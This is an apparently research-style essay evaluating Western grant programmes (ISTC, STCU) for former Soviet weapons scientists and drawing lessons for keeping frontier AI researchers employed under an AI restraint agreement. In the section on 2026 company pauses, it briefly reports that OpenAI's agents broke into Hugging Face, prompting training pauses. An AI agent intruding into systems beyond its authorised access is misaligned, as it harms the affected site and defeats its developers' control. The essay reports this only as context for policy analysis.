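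Selection could in principle produce the whole result. Suppose that grants have no effect, that half of all scientists are well connected abroad, and that 8 percent of these and 29 percent of the others would consider working in one of the four countries. If the well-connected half wins 80 percent of the grants, then 12 percent of grant-holders and 25 percent of the rest would consider it, matching the figures Ball reported. But this requires very strong selection, with the unconnected scientists more than three times as likely to consider going. Milder selection would explain only part of the gap.

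Age may be one source of selection bias. *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, a second paper from the same survey, reports that younger scientists were more likely to hold individualistic norms than a sense of duty to society. Since the State Department wanted senior weapons scientists on its projects, grant-holders may have been older on average and so less willing to go even without a grant. Researchers can record age and adjust for it, but they can hardly do the same for ambition or patriotism.

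Given the result for Russian grants, talent alone probably does not explain the difference. If grants merely marked out the ablest scientists, winners of Russian grants should have been less willing too. Existing Western contacts still might explain it, because a Russian committee had no reason to favour people who had them. It is also possible that Western grants worked, both through the money and through the foreign colleagues and prospect of future projects that came with it.

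Scientists who applied for Western grants and were refused would make a better comparison group than those who never applied, since they, like the grantees, wanted to work with Western funders. But there were only about 72 of them, so if a quarter said they would consider going, the margin of error would be about ten points either way. The lecture summary also combines them with the scientists who never applied.

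Even a perfect comparison would measure only what scientists said they would do, not what they did. Centre officials gave GAO a range for the number of senior weapons scientists, with 30,000 at the low end. If 21 percent of those 30,000 had been willing to work in countries such as North Korea or Iran, that would be 6,300 people. Reported attempts to reach such countries for weapons work, including those of the engineers stopped at the Moscow airport, total perhaps a hundred. Many people who would consider a job there never receive an offer, or turn it down because they don't want to move their children. Some of those who said yes may also have had in mind a university post in Tehran with no connection to weapons.

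The survey could also overstate the grants' effect. A grant-holder who suspected that his answers might reach an American funder had good reason to deny any interest in Iran, while a colleague without a grant could be frank. It also provides little evidence about scientists who would refuse to move but would answer a foreign client's questions by e-mail.

A majority of respondents also favoured controls on the right of weapons researchers to work abroad, which is more support than one might expect from scientists. Sixty-one percent agreed that Western grants had encouraged Russian scientists to do more non-military work, but this was an opinion about scientists in general, and it does not show what respondents had changed in their own laboratories.

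### The nuclear and missile cities

Valentin Tikhonov, a Russian sociologist who specialized in migration, reached some of the places that had been closed to Ball and Gerber. For *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex* (2001), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, he surveyed five nuclear cities, including Sarov and Snezhinsk (formerly Chelyabinsk-70). He also surveyed missile enterprises in Miass, Votkinsk and Korolev.

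More than 62 percent of employees in the nuclear cities earned less than $50 a month, though RFE/RL (2001) reported this figure as if it covered all eight places. At the missile enterprises, between 40 and 55 percent thought they should earn two or three times as much as they did.

| | Nuclear cities | Missile enterprises |
|---|---|---|
| Had to take a second job | 58% | 28% |
| Said their conditions had worsened since 1992 | 89% | 67% |
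| Wanted to work abroad or emigrate | 14% | 25% |

The specialists who were worse off were less eager to leave, the opposite of what the Western programmes assumed. Tikhonov's figures don't show why. Nuclear specialists lived in closed cities and may have thought a job abroad unrealistic. Missile specialists lived in or near open cities, and those in Miass knew colleagues had received offers from North Korea. Within each group, hardship may still have made people more eager to leave, but it clearly wasn't the only factor.

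Scientists may also want to work abroad without wanting to help a foreign weapons programme. At the missile enterprises, 21 percent said they would work in another country's military complex, which is more alarming than wanting to emigrate, though that could include a country such as France. In the nuclear cities, 6 percent were interested in moving anywhere at all. One respondent explained that he would "be working, not robbing or killing".

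Tikhonov described living conditions and did not test the effect of grants, but his figures show how far the aid was from ending hardship when he published. Sarov had received ISTC money for about seven years by then, yet most specialists in the nuclear cities still needed a second job.

According to the same report, willingness to leave had seldom turned into departure. Alexander Pikayev and Jon Wolfsthal, who introduced Tikhonov's findings, knew of only one attempt by a large group to cross the border, the one from Miass in 1992, and of no concrete evidence of other emigration. They mentioned unconfirmed reports that three experts from a former Soviet country had gone over to the Taliban in 2000. According to Dawn's *Leftover nuclear nightmares* (2001), Pikayev later said that many scientists had left the closed cities but had gone to the West. He may have been right, but scientists who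 went to more worrying destinations had good reason to hide it.

### A comparison around an eligibility cutoff

The strongest evidence that small grants changed what Soviet scientists did comes from a programme that did not focus on weapons. In December 1992 the financier George Soros announced that he would give $100 million over two years to support scientists in the former Soviet Union. His International Science Foundation paid the first emergency grants within four months of announcing them. More than 26,000 people who did basic research each received $500, about a year's salary.

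To move this fast, the foundation used a simple rule. Any applicant who had published three articles in approved journals between 1988 and 1993 qualified after signing a statement that they had earned no more than $1,000 in 1992, had not worked abroad for more than three months that year and meant to spend most of 1993 on their research. The economist Ina Ganguli realised that this rule had created a nearly fair test of the grants. In her example, one physicist published an article in 1988 and two more in 1992, while another published one in 1987 and two in 1992. Their records were almost the same, but only the first could get the money.

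*Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011) used publications to compare what became of scientists on either side of the eligibility line. Many who qualified did not apply, so being just over the line raised a scientist's chance of having a grant by only about 13 percentage points. Any average improvement among those just over the line had to come from that 13 percent. Ganguli therefore divided the average difference by 0.13 to find the effect on someone who got a grant because of the rule.

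By this method a grant added about 1.9 articles between 1994 and 1997, when scientists just below the line published 1.7. It also kept people in science, raising the chance that they published anything between 1998 and 2002 by about 41 percentage points, from about 50 percent for those just below the line. The standard error is 17 points, so the real effect could easily be half as large. Ganguli found the effect on staying in science only outside Moscow, where there were fewer other jobs and grants. The published version, Ganguli (2017), reports the same two results and describes the effects as long-lasting.

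Her results on emigration are weaker, and she explains that theory gives no clear prediction. A scientist who can feed his family for a year has less need to leave, but $500 would also buy a plane ticket. Across the whole sample she found no statistically significant effect. In Moscow a grant appeared to cut emigration by 32 percentage points. That is hard to take at face value, because only 10 percent of the scientists just below the line in the full sample had emigrated, and the Moscow rate would have to have been several times higher. The estimate does suggest that the money reduced emigration there, though probably by much less.

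The foundation also gave about 2,000 of the best scientists $1,000 each to divide among their research teams. Ganguli compared these team leaders with similar scientists who had just missed out, and found that the leaders were 5.7 percentage points more likely to emigrate. She suspects that the money kept their research going long enough for foreign employers to want them. If so, a funder trying to keep experts at home could make the best of them easier for employers abroad to hire.

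Ganguli's measure of emigration has a more basic problem when applied to weapons experts. She counted a scientist as having emigrated if he later published from a foreign address, and as having left science if he stopped publishing. She could not have distinguished a physicist who joined a secret weapons programme in Iran from one who left science to run a shop in Russia, since neither would publish. Most of the people she studied also had no weapons experience. Still, her study is much better evidence than a comparison of volunteers for the claim that a few hundred dollars can keep a scientist in his profession. A scientist who still has a profession has more to lose by selling his skills.

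### Favourable and sceptical verdicts

The first official evaluation came before any of these studies. In 1996 the National Research Council judged the ISTC "modest in cost, relatively noncontroversial, and successful". Its committee had visited institutes and talked to scientists, and it noted that grants had reached more than 12,000 people in five countries. It also warned that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs could do great damage, and that the centre could not by itself prevent determined espionage. It judged the centre by the more modest goal of reducing scientists' incentives to sell what they knew.

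The founding agreement set the goal of reducing scientists' incentive to sell their skills, so the committee was fair to judge the centre by it. But paying underpaid scientists for civilian work reduces that incentive almost by definition, and the committee could not say whether the reduction had changed anyone's behaviour. Danilenko started work in Iran the same year the committee published its verdict.

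In 1998 Alessi and Lehman measured the centre's progress mainly by the number of people it had supported. By then 593 projects worth nearly $175 million had involved 21,000 scientists and engineers, more than the American laboratories at Livermore and Los Alamos employed together. They wrote that the centre had kept thousands of weapons scientists at home, but also that these scientists preferred to stay there. If so, many would have stayed without a grant, and the centre cannot take credit for keeping all 21,000 at home. They acknowledged that the centre could not guarantee success, because some people would sell their skills for enough money.

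Both verdicts relied on counts of participants, which turned out to be a poor measure. By 2007 GAO had found that more than half the people in its sample from the Energy Department's programme claimed no weapons experience. By the end of 2006 the ISTC in Moscow had counted 67,684 participants since 1994, and the Kyiv centre about 17,300. The total of about 85,000 is more than the highest estimate of the number of senior weapons scientists in the whole Soviet Union. Some people probably appear in both counts, but many of the rest must have been junior staff or people who had never worked on weapons. From 2000 onwards, projects for partners such as companies accounted for a third to more than half of the ISTC's project money, and the ISTC required no minimum share of weapons scientists on them.

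Sharon Weiner, an American political scientist, made the most thorough criticism of such counts in the late 2000s, after extensive interviews and archival research. She argued that the science centres, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention and the Nuclear Cities Initiative had largely failed. They were meant to provide short-term income and then help experts into civilian careers, but few experts had found new jobs. Over time each programme came to stress how many people it had engaged rather than how many it had redirected. A physicist who spent ten days on a project and the rest of the year on warheads would count as engaged. The programmes also paid less attention to whether participants had weapons skills at all.

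Weiner thought the change also did political harm. It contributed to serious disputes between Moscow and Washington, and she warned that such measures could upset the fragile support for the programmes in the United States. Programme managers could have predicted some of this. A count of participants rises every year that the money continues, so it looks good in reports to Congress, but an auditor may ask who the participants are.

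Weiner and the programmes' defenders were partly answering different questions. A grant that pays a designer for fifty days a year may be enough to make him ignore an Iranian offer, even if he never leaves his weapons institute. The programme would then have failed to move him into civilian work but may have kept him from spreading his skills. Ball and Gerber's results support the idea that grants can have this effect, though not conclusively, and Weiner's argument does not rule it out. But any such success might not last, because a designer who has not found another career could be tempted again when the grant ends.

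On the evidence as a whole, the grants probably made some Russian scientists less willing to work for dangerous employers, and they very probably helped keep people in research. Nobody knows how many transfers of weapons skills they prevented, and the number could be anywhere from none to dozens.

### Who had a stake in the result

Many of the people who judged the programmes were connected to them. Alessi and Lehman had both sat on the ISTC's board. The National Research Council belongs to the National Academies, and Schweitzer had come from the National Academy of Sciences to run the ISTC. The Academy later joined the centre's Partners Program. Ball worked at Livermore, which ran some of the projects in the Energy Department's programme, and the State Department paid for her survey of whether its own grants worked.

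Ball and Gerber's two main findings were that the danger was still real, since a fifth of scientists would consider going, and that the programmes reduced it. Both findings supported more spending, and their conference paper ended by warning against pulling back. The State Department would have had a harder time asking for money if they had found that hardly anyone would go or that grants made no difference. This doesn't make the findings wrong, and Ball and Gerber were open about their funding, but a second team with a different sponsor should have repeated the survey, preferably with access to the Atomic Energy Ministry's institutes.

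Independent researchers also depended on the programmes for access. Smithson, who investigated the chemical and biological institutes, thanked the ISTC for arranging interviews with scientists who held its grants, and noted that some organisations might not have been so cooperative. She still criticised the programmes, but the scientists a funder introduces are likely to be among its more satisfied grantees, and those whose applications failed would have given a different account.

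The critics had incentives too. GAO works for Congress and builds its reputation by finding waste, so it looked more closely at who had received money than at who might have been tempted to share their skills without it. Carnegie had an interest in drawing attention to the danger, and some of the specialists Tikhonov interviewed may have hoped that an alarming answer would bring help. The Russian institutes had reason to exaggerate the danger to Western donors and to deny it to Moscow.

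Ganguli had less at stake because she studied a programme that had ended more than ten years earlier. She was also at least willing to report an unwelcome result, that the programme's team grants had increased emigration, which Soros had wanted to prevent.

### What a new programme should record

The ISTC could have made a much better evaluation possible at little cost if, before the first payment, its founders had listed the people who mattered, including those who would get no money. The list would have to describe what each person could do, since much of the skill is tacit, as *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* stresses for biological weapons. An entry such as "ran the fermenters for six years" would be more useful to an evaluator than a job title or a degree.

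When there is not enough money for everyone, a programme could choose some recipients by lot. In March 2001, the State Department could pay for only 31 of 92 acceptable proposals. Officials could have funded the ten most worrying teams outright and drawn the other 21 by lot from the remaining 82, leaving 61 unpaid teams that differed from the 21 only by chance. The draw might have left out a dangerous team, but the department was going to leave out 61 teams in any case. A published points score would also work, as Soros's rule did, and would be quicker than reviewing every proposal at length.

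An AI programme might have enough money to pay all 5,000 or so frontier staff, leaving no unpaid group for comparison. Its managers could still vary the terms, for example by offering some people a salary alone and others a salary with a research post, and compare the results. They would have to measure more than leaks, because leaks could be too rare to show whether the programme worked. If one person in 500 joined a secret project within five years, that would be ten people out of 5,000. Halving that number would leave five, a difference that could easily arise by chance even if inspectors found everyone who joined.

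Offers are more common than sales, so evaluators should ask about offers. Once a year an interviewer could ask everyone on the list, paid or unpaid, whether anybody had approached them about restricted work and how they had replied. If 5 percent of 600 people were approached each year, the interviewer would hear of 30 cases, enough to learn who was recruiting and which skills they wanted. People will report approaches only if they trust that doing so won't get them into trouble, so the police should not conduct the interviews. The same interview should cover foreign trips, consulting and teaching. A count of emigrants would miss all three, including the training of foreigners that worried Parrish and Robinson.

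Evaluators can check some of these answers against public records instead of relying on anyone's honesty. In a separate study, Ganguli found that after Russian scientists moved to the United States, citations to their Soviet-era papers rose compared with citations to similar papers by scientists who stayed. The increase was larger in chemistry and the life sciences than in physics and mathematics. An evaluator could use the same method to see whether a foreign research community had begun to use an emigrant's ideas, as long as that community published its work. The method would be less useful under a restraint agreement on AI, because everyone who had done restricted research would have to stop publishing on it, so one researcher's silence would not stand out.

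Managers should also report separately how many people they reached, how many days of work they paid for, and how many people left weapons work for good. Reporting a single total makes it easy to add the easy cases to the hard ones, as the science centres did. Someone other than the funder should hold the data and receive the money to analyse it before anybody knows the results. They should keep the list for at least twenty years, since Danilenko's name reached the newspapers about fifteen years after he first went to Iran.

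## Ending the support, and what happens to the weapons team

The grants that kept weapons scientists away from foreign buyers also kept their teams together, and an intact team can go back to building weapons for its own government. This made it hard to decide when to end the grants. Stopping too early might push experts toward Iran or North Korea, while continuing too long might subsidise a weapons laboratory that Russia could by then afford to run itself.

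### Whether the grants preserved Russian weapons teams

By the mid-1990s some members of the US Congress were arguing that American money was helping to build Russia's future military strength. In 1995 GAO gave the ISTC a generally favourable report, but pointed out that most of the scientists the centre paid still worked at institutes that did weapons research, and that it often funded only part of their time. According to the National Research Council's *The ISTC After Two Years* (1996), ISTC officials replied that the centre had never aimed to stop all weapons research in the former Soviet Union.

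The grants did more to hold teams together at some institutes than at others. Arzamas-16, with about 20,000 employees, had not really reduced its scientific and engineering staff despite its budget cuts. According to the Council, this was because the government let few staff leave, the Russian economy offered few other jobs, and they preferred to keep everyone on even if that meant lower pay. About 1,200 people there worked half-time on ISTC projects, equivalent to 600 full-time jobs, or 3 percent of the workforce (though a larger share of the scientists). The warhead team would probably have stayed together without the grants. At some other institutes, the ISTC supplied between 10 and 50 percent of the budget, and foreign money may have decided whether a team survived.

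The biological institute at Obolensk had lost half its staff since 1990, including many of its best scientists. Only 7 percent of the scientists on ISTC grants had a background in chemical or biological weapons, so the Council thought funders were neglecting such institutes. These institutes seemed to need the money most, but they were also where funders could least easily tell what the teams they were keeping together were doing, because offensive and defensive biology look so alike and talks to settle doubts about Russia's programme had stalled.

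Some projects may have made the teams stronger. Soviet secrecy had kept scientists from knowing what people in neighbouring laboratories did, and by March 1996 more than 100 ISTC projects involved more than one institute. The Council counted this among the centre's most important contributions because it exposed weapons scientists to new ways of thinking. But Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives this kind of isolation between scientists as one reason secret biological programmes fail, so a government that restarted one might have benefited from contacts its scientists had made on civilian projects.

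Sokolski and Riisager (2002), in *Beyond Nunn-Lugar*, made the criticism more directly. The American Nunn-Lugar programmes, named after two senators, helped Russia secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. Their working group listed concerns from congressional hearings and official reviews, including that Washington had monitored its aid to weapons institutes so poorly that in some cases it could have helped maintain Russia's weapons capabilities. The group also cited a poll in which more than a third of Russian university students said they would consider working in a closed nuclear city. A laboratory with such recruits can replace its designers as they retire if enough experienced ones remain to teach them.

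By 2007 the scientists whom the grants kept in place may not have posed much of a proliferation danger. The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Quits $1Bln Aid for Weapons Program* (2011) reports that Russian and Ukrainian laboratory officials told GAO the US Energy Department's grants had kept key staff from emigrating to the United States or other advanced countries. The officials also said there was little danger of anyone moving to a country of concern. If so, American taxpayers were paying in part to keep weapons scientists from moving to the United States.

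Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon nonproliferation official, told the newspaper that by supporting weapons institutes, the ISTC had probably undone whatever good it did. Kevin Ryan, a retired US Army general at Harvard, disagreed. He said that even if the aid had helped Russia's military institutes, they threatened the United States much less than Iran's and North Korea's weapons programmes did. Ryan also said that Russia and the United States were not on the verge of war, but he was speaking before Russia invaded Ukraine.

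The sums give Ryan some support. Russia had just begun a $700 billion programme to modernise its forces by 2020, while the ISTC had spent about $1 billion in Russia over 17 years, or roughly $60 million a year. The grants can hardly have affected what Russia could buy in 2011. They could have mattered more in 1995, when the state was months behind with wages, because a designer who left for good that year would have been hard to replace later at any price.

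### Dispersing a team, keeping it, or letting its skills fade

Breakout time depends partly on what a government or funder does with a team that no longer builds weapons. Suppose a team would need twelve months to produce a new weapon if everyone were at work. If the team stays together on civilian projects, its government might recall it in a month, making the breakout time about thirteen months.

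If the members have scattered into ordinary jobs around the country, the government might need six months to find and rehire them, and some would refuse. The breakout time would then be at least eighteen months. But no colleagues or director would be there to notice if a foreign buyer contacted one of them. West Germany's rocket engineers had scattered by 1960, and Egypt hired a whole team of them.

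If nobody practises the work or trains successors, the loss of tacit knowledge that MacKenzie and Spinardi described can lengthen breakout time by years. But skills fade slowly, and idle experts have the strongest reasons to sell theirs in the first few years, while those skills are still fresh.

Schweitzer reports in *Containing Russia's Nuclear Firebirds* that the Russian physicist who lectured in Iran, evidently Danilenko, applied for an ISTC grant in the mid-1990s. Reviewers approved his project, but none of the funders thought it important enough to pay for. By Schweitzer's account, the physicist was already involved with Iran when he applied, so the lack of a grant cannot explain the first contact, though it might have affected how long he stayed.

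Keeping a team whole is easier to justify when the civilian work is useful. Sokolski and Riisager's working group proposed that former biological weapons experts set up and run a disease-reporting network in Russia, modeled on an existing one in New Mexico. A doctor who saw a suspicious set of symptoms could file a report in under a minute. The group estimated that a worldwide network of 10,000 reporting stations would cost only $10 million to $20 million. In early 2002, the US Defense and Energy Departments agreed to fund the system in Russia and several other former Soviet republics. The work would have used the experts' knowledge of dangerous diseases, and kept it fresh, without requiring them to grow any pathogens.

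A funder could also pay the existing team while the danger of a sale was greatest, but refuse to pay anyone hired after the programme began. The team would then shrink through retirement, and its government's breakout time would lengthen without anybody losing an income. This takes a long time. If the youngest designers were 35 in 1991, they would have reached 65 in 2021.

### An exit that the funders kept postponing

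The American plan of the mid-1990s allowed much less time than that, since it would have almost ended funding by 2003. The National Research Council said the ISTC's founders had recognised that one or two years of support would not be enough for a permanent change of career. It described the centre as a bridge to a civilian economy, and asked how long the bridge had to be and what was at the other end. It found no realistic answer at Arzamas-16, where the staff hoped to become an international research centre within five or ten years. That would have required new money, modern buildings and an open city.

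The United States continued its support after 2003, and in 2011 it was still providing about a third of the money for the ISTC's projects. The European Union provided another third. Congress had asked the executive branch to find other ways to pay for such programmes, but their costs had risen. Supporters wanted to spend more on the existing projects, while critics insisted that the projects start paying for themselves as soon as possible.

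Sokolski and Riisager's group suggested pairing programmes that could never make a profit with ones that could. Its largest proposal was to let Russia store other countries' spent reactor fuel of American origin for a fee. This business might have been worth $15 billion over ten years, and part of the income would have gone to nonproliferation. That would have freed the programmes from annual votes in Congress. It would also have given the Russian nuclear industry a large income, which it could have used to keep its weapons teams together.

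The ISTC made smaller attempts at the same thing. It trained scientists in business management, helped them with patents, and eventually drew up plans to make selected institutes self-sustaining. Schweitzer writes that the results fell short, and blames "misguided pronouncements" about how simple it is to bring a technology to market. Money for projects in Russia began to shrink in the early 2000s, at about the time the ISTC's staff neared its peak of 253.

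Ending the support was difficult partly because the founders had never said what would count as finished, and a low-paid expert always has some incentive to sell his skills. In 2007, senior officials at many of the laboratories told GAO that they no longer needed Western money, which would have been a reasonable signal to begin winding down.

### Russia's withdrawal

Russia ended the arrangement before its funders did. On 11 August 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev signed a decree announcing that Russia would leave the ISTC, and in July 2011 a diplomatic note set the date for 2015. Leaving was legally simple because the Russian parliament had never ratified the agreement, so the government only had to stop applying it provisionally. Closing the offices took longer, and in April 2011 the centre's director, Adriaan van der Meer, was still negotiating how to wind down 355 Russian projects worth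 about $155 million.

Sergei Kislyak, who had negotiated the ISTC's creation and was now Russia's ambassador in Washington, told The Moscow Times, "The mission has been accomplished." Russia was pumping more oil than Saudi Arabia and held almost $500 billion in currency reserves, and its government regarded foreign aid as an embarrassing reminder of the 1990s. Officials also objected to assistance programmes that reached into the country's security establishment. Ryan thought the Russian security service feared that Russian scientists on joint projects would let secrets slip, just as the FBI feared American scientists would.

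The Americans had complaints too. In 2008 Congress discovered that some institutes receiving US aid were also working on Iran's nuclear programme, including the power reactor at Bushehr. Congress objected, although Russia had never hidden that it was building the reactor.

Schweitzer regretted the withdrawal but did not think the old relationship could have continued. Foreign governments had designed the ISTC for a bankrupt Russia. They paid for and inspected the work, and the Russians applied for funding. He writes that reviewers had warned for years that the centre had to change as Russia grew richer. The staff drafted a new statement of purpose, but Russia resisted it and it was never adopted. Many Russian scientists wanted the centre to stay and pointed to its scientific results. Schweitzer thought this argument was a stretch, since governments had founded the centre mainly to prevent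 the spread of weapons, with science second. He also feared that its departure would revive Western worries about leaks and cut Russian researchers off from foreign colleagues.

The funders probably lost more in access to the institutes than in influence over scientists' pay. By 2010 a few thousand dollars a year mattered less to a Russian scientist than it had in 1995, but the grants still let foreigners visit institutes and talk to the staff in private. If the parties had agreed in the 1990s that Russia would take over a growing share of the costs as its economy recovered, some of those visits might have continued after the money stopped. But Russia would have had to want the visits, and its complaint about foreign intrusion suggests that it did not.

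### The two centres in 2026

The ISTC moved to Kazakhstan, and the Astana Times' *ISTC Opens Headquarters in Kazakhstan* reports that the country became its official host under an agreement signed on 9 December 2015, with offices at Nazarbayev University in Astana. According to ISTC's *Governing Board Members*, the member states now share the board equally, apart from one rotating seat. The ISTC reported that Armenia, the European Union, Georgia, Japan, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Norway, South Korea, Tajikistan and the United States sent representatives to its 79th board meeting.

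It provides much less funding than it used to. Schweitzer counted more than $1.3 billion in funding by 2011, and the executive director, Angelieva (2025), in *Kazakhstan*, gives a total of about $1.5 billion. Both figures are rounded, but they suggest that annual spending fell from around $75 million to around $15 million.

The work has also moved away from weapons scientists. In December 2025, the ISTC announced, its board approved three Japanese-funded projects on how wild cereals adapt to radioactive contamination, how to make hydrogen with sunlight, and how to make it from farm waste. The ISTC says it also helped run a conference in Bishkek in November 2026 on diseases that pass from animals to people.

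The United States still appears to belong to the ISTC. The ISTC's board chairman in December 2025 was Ronald Lehman, an American who advises the director of Lawrence Livermore. On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, but the ISTC was not among them.

The STCU is one of 66 international bodies that the United States has decided to leave. *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), published in the Federal Register, orders all agencies to take immediate steps to withdraw "as soon as possible" but sets no date, so it does not show that the formal exit is complete. The State Department described the 66 bodies collectively as redundant, mismanaged, wasteful or harmful to American interests, which explains little about why the STCU was on the list.

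The STCU still has its headquarters in Kyiv and branches in Azerbaijan, Georgia, Moldova and Uzbekistan. NTI, an American nuclear security nonprofit, lists the center's funders as Canada, the European Union and the United States. Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center* (2026) reports that the STCU has put over $470 million into nearly 2,400 projects, and that its board, with American representatives present, approved $16.2 million for 2025. The European Union remains a funder.

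Much of the STCU's recent work is training for emergencies. Science|Business' *US withdraws from multiple global research and technology organisations* mentions courses on chemical, biological and nuclear attacks in countries including Moldova, Albania and Armenia. But the centre had also been helping Ukrainian scientists displaced by the Russian invasion. Some of them may have the combination of useful skills and lost income that worried governments in 1992, so the United States is leaving when part of the original reason for the centre has returned.

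### An AI team that could restart

Under a restraint agreement on AI, a government might want to keep its frontier staff together on permitted work, such as medical models. They would be easy to find and unlikely to join a foreign project, but they could restart forbidden research within weeks. Unlike Russia's preserved warhead teams, which could add only to an existing arsenal, an AI team that restarted would be building something no country had.

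The trained models make this worse. Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window* that no government can yet prove to another that it has deleted a model, because training normally leaves many copies on different machines. A stored model keeps its abilities, unlike a welder who has not welded for ten years. If a government had kept a model that could do AI research, letting its researchers' skills fade might hardly lengthen the government's breakout time.

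A short breakout time can also help an agreement survive. Gan models a government that discovers cheating in time and restarts its own development if recovering its position is worth the extra cost and risk. It can restart only if it still has people who know how. Gan finds that between equally capable countries, an agreement holds only if a cheater's lead would have to reach a certain length before it became decisive.

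Suppose that a six-month lead would be decisive, and that inspectors discover a secret project after three months. If the other side has kept its team and can restart in one month, the cheating side is four months ahead, which isn't enough. If the other side has dispersed its team and needs eight months to rebuild it, the cheating side is eleven months ahead and wins. But if both sides had dispersed their teams, the cheating side would also need eight months to rebuild. If inspectors noticed the hiring after three months, the other side could start rebuilding then, and the lead would be only three months. Mutual dispersal is therefore the safest of these cases, as long as each side can verify that the other has done it. If they can't, each has a good reason to keep its team.

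The terms for leaving an agreement affect this choice. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose four months because a company has built a frontier data centre in about that time, and he wanted members to have time to stay ahead of an outsider that was catching up. That calculation doesn't account for staff. A state that had kept its team could start work the day the notice expired, while one that had dispersed it might need most of a year, so a short notice period gives states a reason to keep their teams.

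Finke also warns that developers who expect a fixed term to end without renewal could spend its last years preparing to restart. Companies would have good reason to rehire during those years, and the limits might have to tighten just before they expired. Raising the compute limit in steps, as he envisages, would give developers less reason to rush, because the restrictions would not all end on one date.

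Scher and colleagues prefer a much longer halt. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Over several decades most of today's researchers would retire, and a state would lose much of its capacity to restart unless it trained successors. Scher and colleagues would probably see that loss as an advantage, but it would also leave fewer people able to judge whether a restart was safe, or to recognise forbidden work during an inspection.

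Barnett looks at the opposite capacity, a government's ability to stop AI development if it decides to. He thinks a halt of more than a few months would need some limits on research, which governments could enforce partly by tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly. He also thinks that because few people can advance the frontier, it might be hard to recruit them into a secret programme unnoticed. Tracking researchers and noticing secret recruitment are both easier if the researchers work in a few known places, so Barnett's approach gives governments a reason to keep teams together, even though that shortens breakout time.

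A single AI project under global monitoring, one of the conditions Scher and colleagues set for ending the halt, might ease the conflict. If researchers from both sides worked in the same laboratory, they would keep their skills in practice, but no government would have sole use of them. The ISTC's scientists, by contrast, stayed in their own institutes under their own directors. Finke doubts that states would agree to a joint project, because it would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation and could become more powerful than some of its members. Even if they did agree, each government could call its own researchers home, and they would bring back what they had learned in the project.

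## Planning for AI researchers under a restraint agreement

The ISTC's founders wrote its rules after the Soviet institutes had run out of money. Planners of a halt to frontier AI could write theirs before researchers lose their funding. Scher and colleagues have made a start in Articles VIII and IX of their draft agreement, which cover restricted research and the people who do it.

### What the draft agreement provides

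Under Article VIII, a country would have to prevent prohibited research on its own territory and could not help such research anywhere else, whether by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Each government would have to stop the part that took place on its territory.

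Under Article IX, each country would have a domestic agency that got to know the researchers whose work came close to what was prohibited, told them the limits and punished violations. The agency would also run a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries, so that someone who found a much cheaper way to train any model while improving a medical one could hand the result over instead of hiding or publishing it. International officials might interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in risky organisations.

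Scher and colleagues cite the ISTC as a precedent for monitoring researchers' employment and as evidence that incentives can work alongside penalties. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2026 *Summary* of the draft likewise describes the centre as a peaceful alternative for Soviet nuclear researchers. The ISTC is a fair precedent for incentives but a poor one for monitoring. Its funders knew little about what scientists did outside its projects, so an agency that copied it would not notice a researcher who spent his other days on a secret project.

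Neither article specifies who would pay researchers, how much, for what work or for how long. According to MIRI, an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would set the budget of the agreement's technical body, so the two governments could pay researchers from a joint fund. Each government could instead pay its own researchers. That would be simpler, but the other government could not easily tell whether a payment was keeping a researcher out of forbidden work or keeping him available to resume it.

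Article IX's penalties would give researchers a reason to obey the law, but those who lost their jobs because of the agreement would still need other work.

### Other proposals, and the pauses of 2026

How many researchers an agreement would idle depends partly on whether it lets safety research continue. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the AI Futures Project wants a treaty that slows the race but continues research on getting AI systems to do what people intend and on containing those that don't. It rejects a complete and permanent pause, which it calls Plan S. Many frontier researchers could move to safety work under Plan A, far more than under Plan S. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, based on an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, adds that each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked, so each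 would probably look after its own staff too.

The most practical proposals come from a forum post about companies that pause voluntarily. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that a company will avoid pausing if it expects its best researchers to be angry and leave. It suggests that companies:

- warn staff when a pause looks likely within a year, perhaps with the help of an internal betting market
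- keep an up-to-date plan for who would move to which job
- offer paid time off to people who are unhappy with the change
- persuade rival companies to make the same commitment

A reader of the post added that companies should pay people mainly in money that keeps its value if the research stops. The post is about a single company whose staff could leave for a competitor. A restraint agreement would also close the competitor's frontier laboratory, so staff would be less tempted to move, but the halt might last for years instead of months.

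Companies paused some of their work in 2026. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* records that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the company had stopped training the models involved. OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), describes a two-week pause in part of its training and a longer hold on its largest planned run, which it restarted on 28 August. In late September the Associated Press reported a further pause, which OpenAI said it would end only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

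These pauses are weak evidence of how staff would react to a five-year halt. A company can wait out two weeks without finding anyone a new job, and its engineers keep their salaries, shares and colleagues. Many of the same engineers are also needed to build safeguards. An open-ended pause is better evidence. If OpenAI and its competitors recorded how many people they moved, to what work, how many resigned and where those people went, planners would have data on AI staff and could rely less on surveys of Russian physicists.

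### How AI staff differ from weapons scientists

A senior weapons scientist could earn at most $4,840 a year from the ISTC, which was often more than his institute paid him. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's share-based pay alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. Altman said that year that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though he had reason to exaggerate a competitor's tactics. A government could not realistically raise these researchers' incomes and could only replace part of the pay they lost under a restraint agreement. Nobody has tested whether that reduces the temptation to take forbidden work as much as lifting someone out of poverty does.

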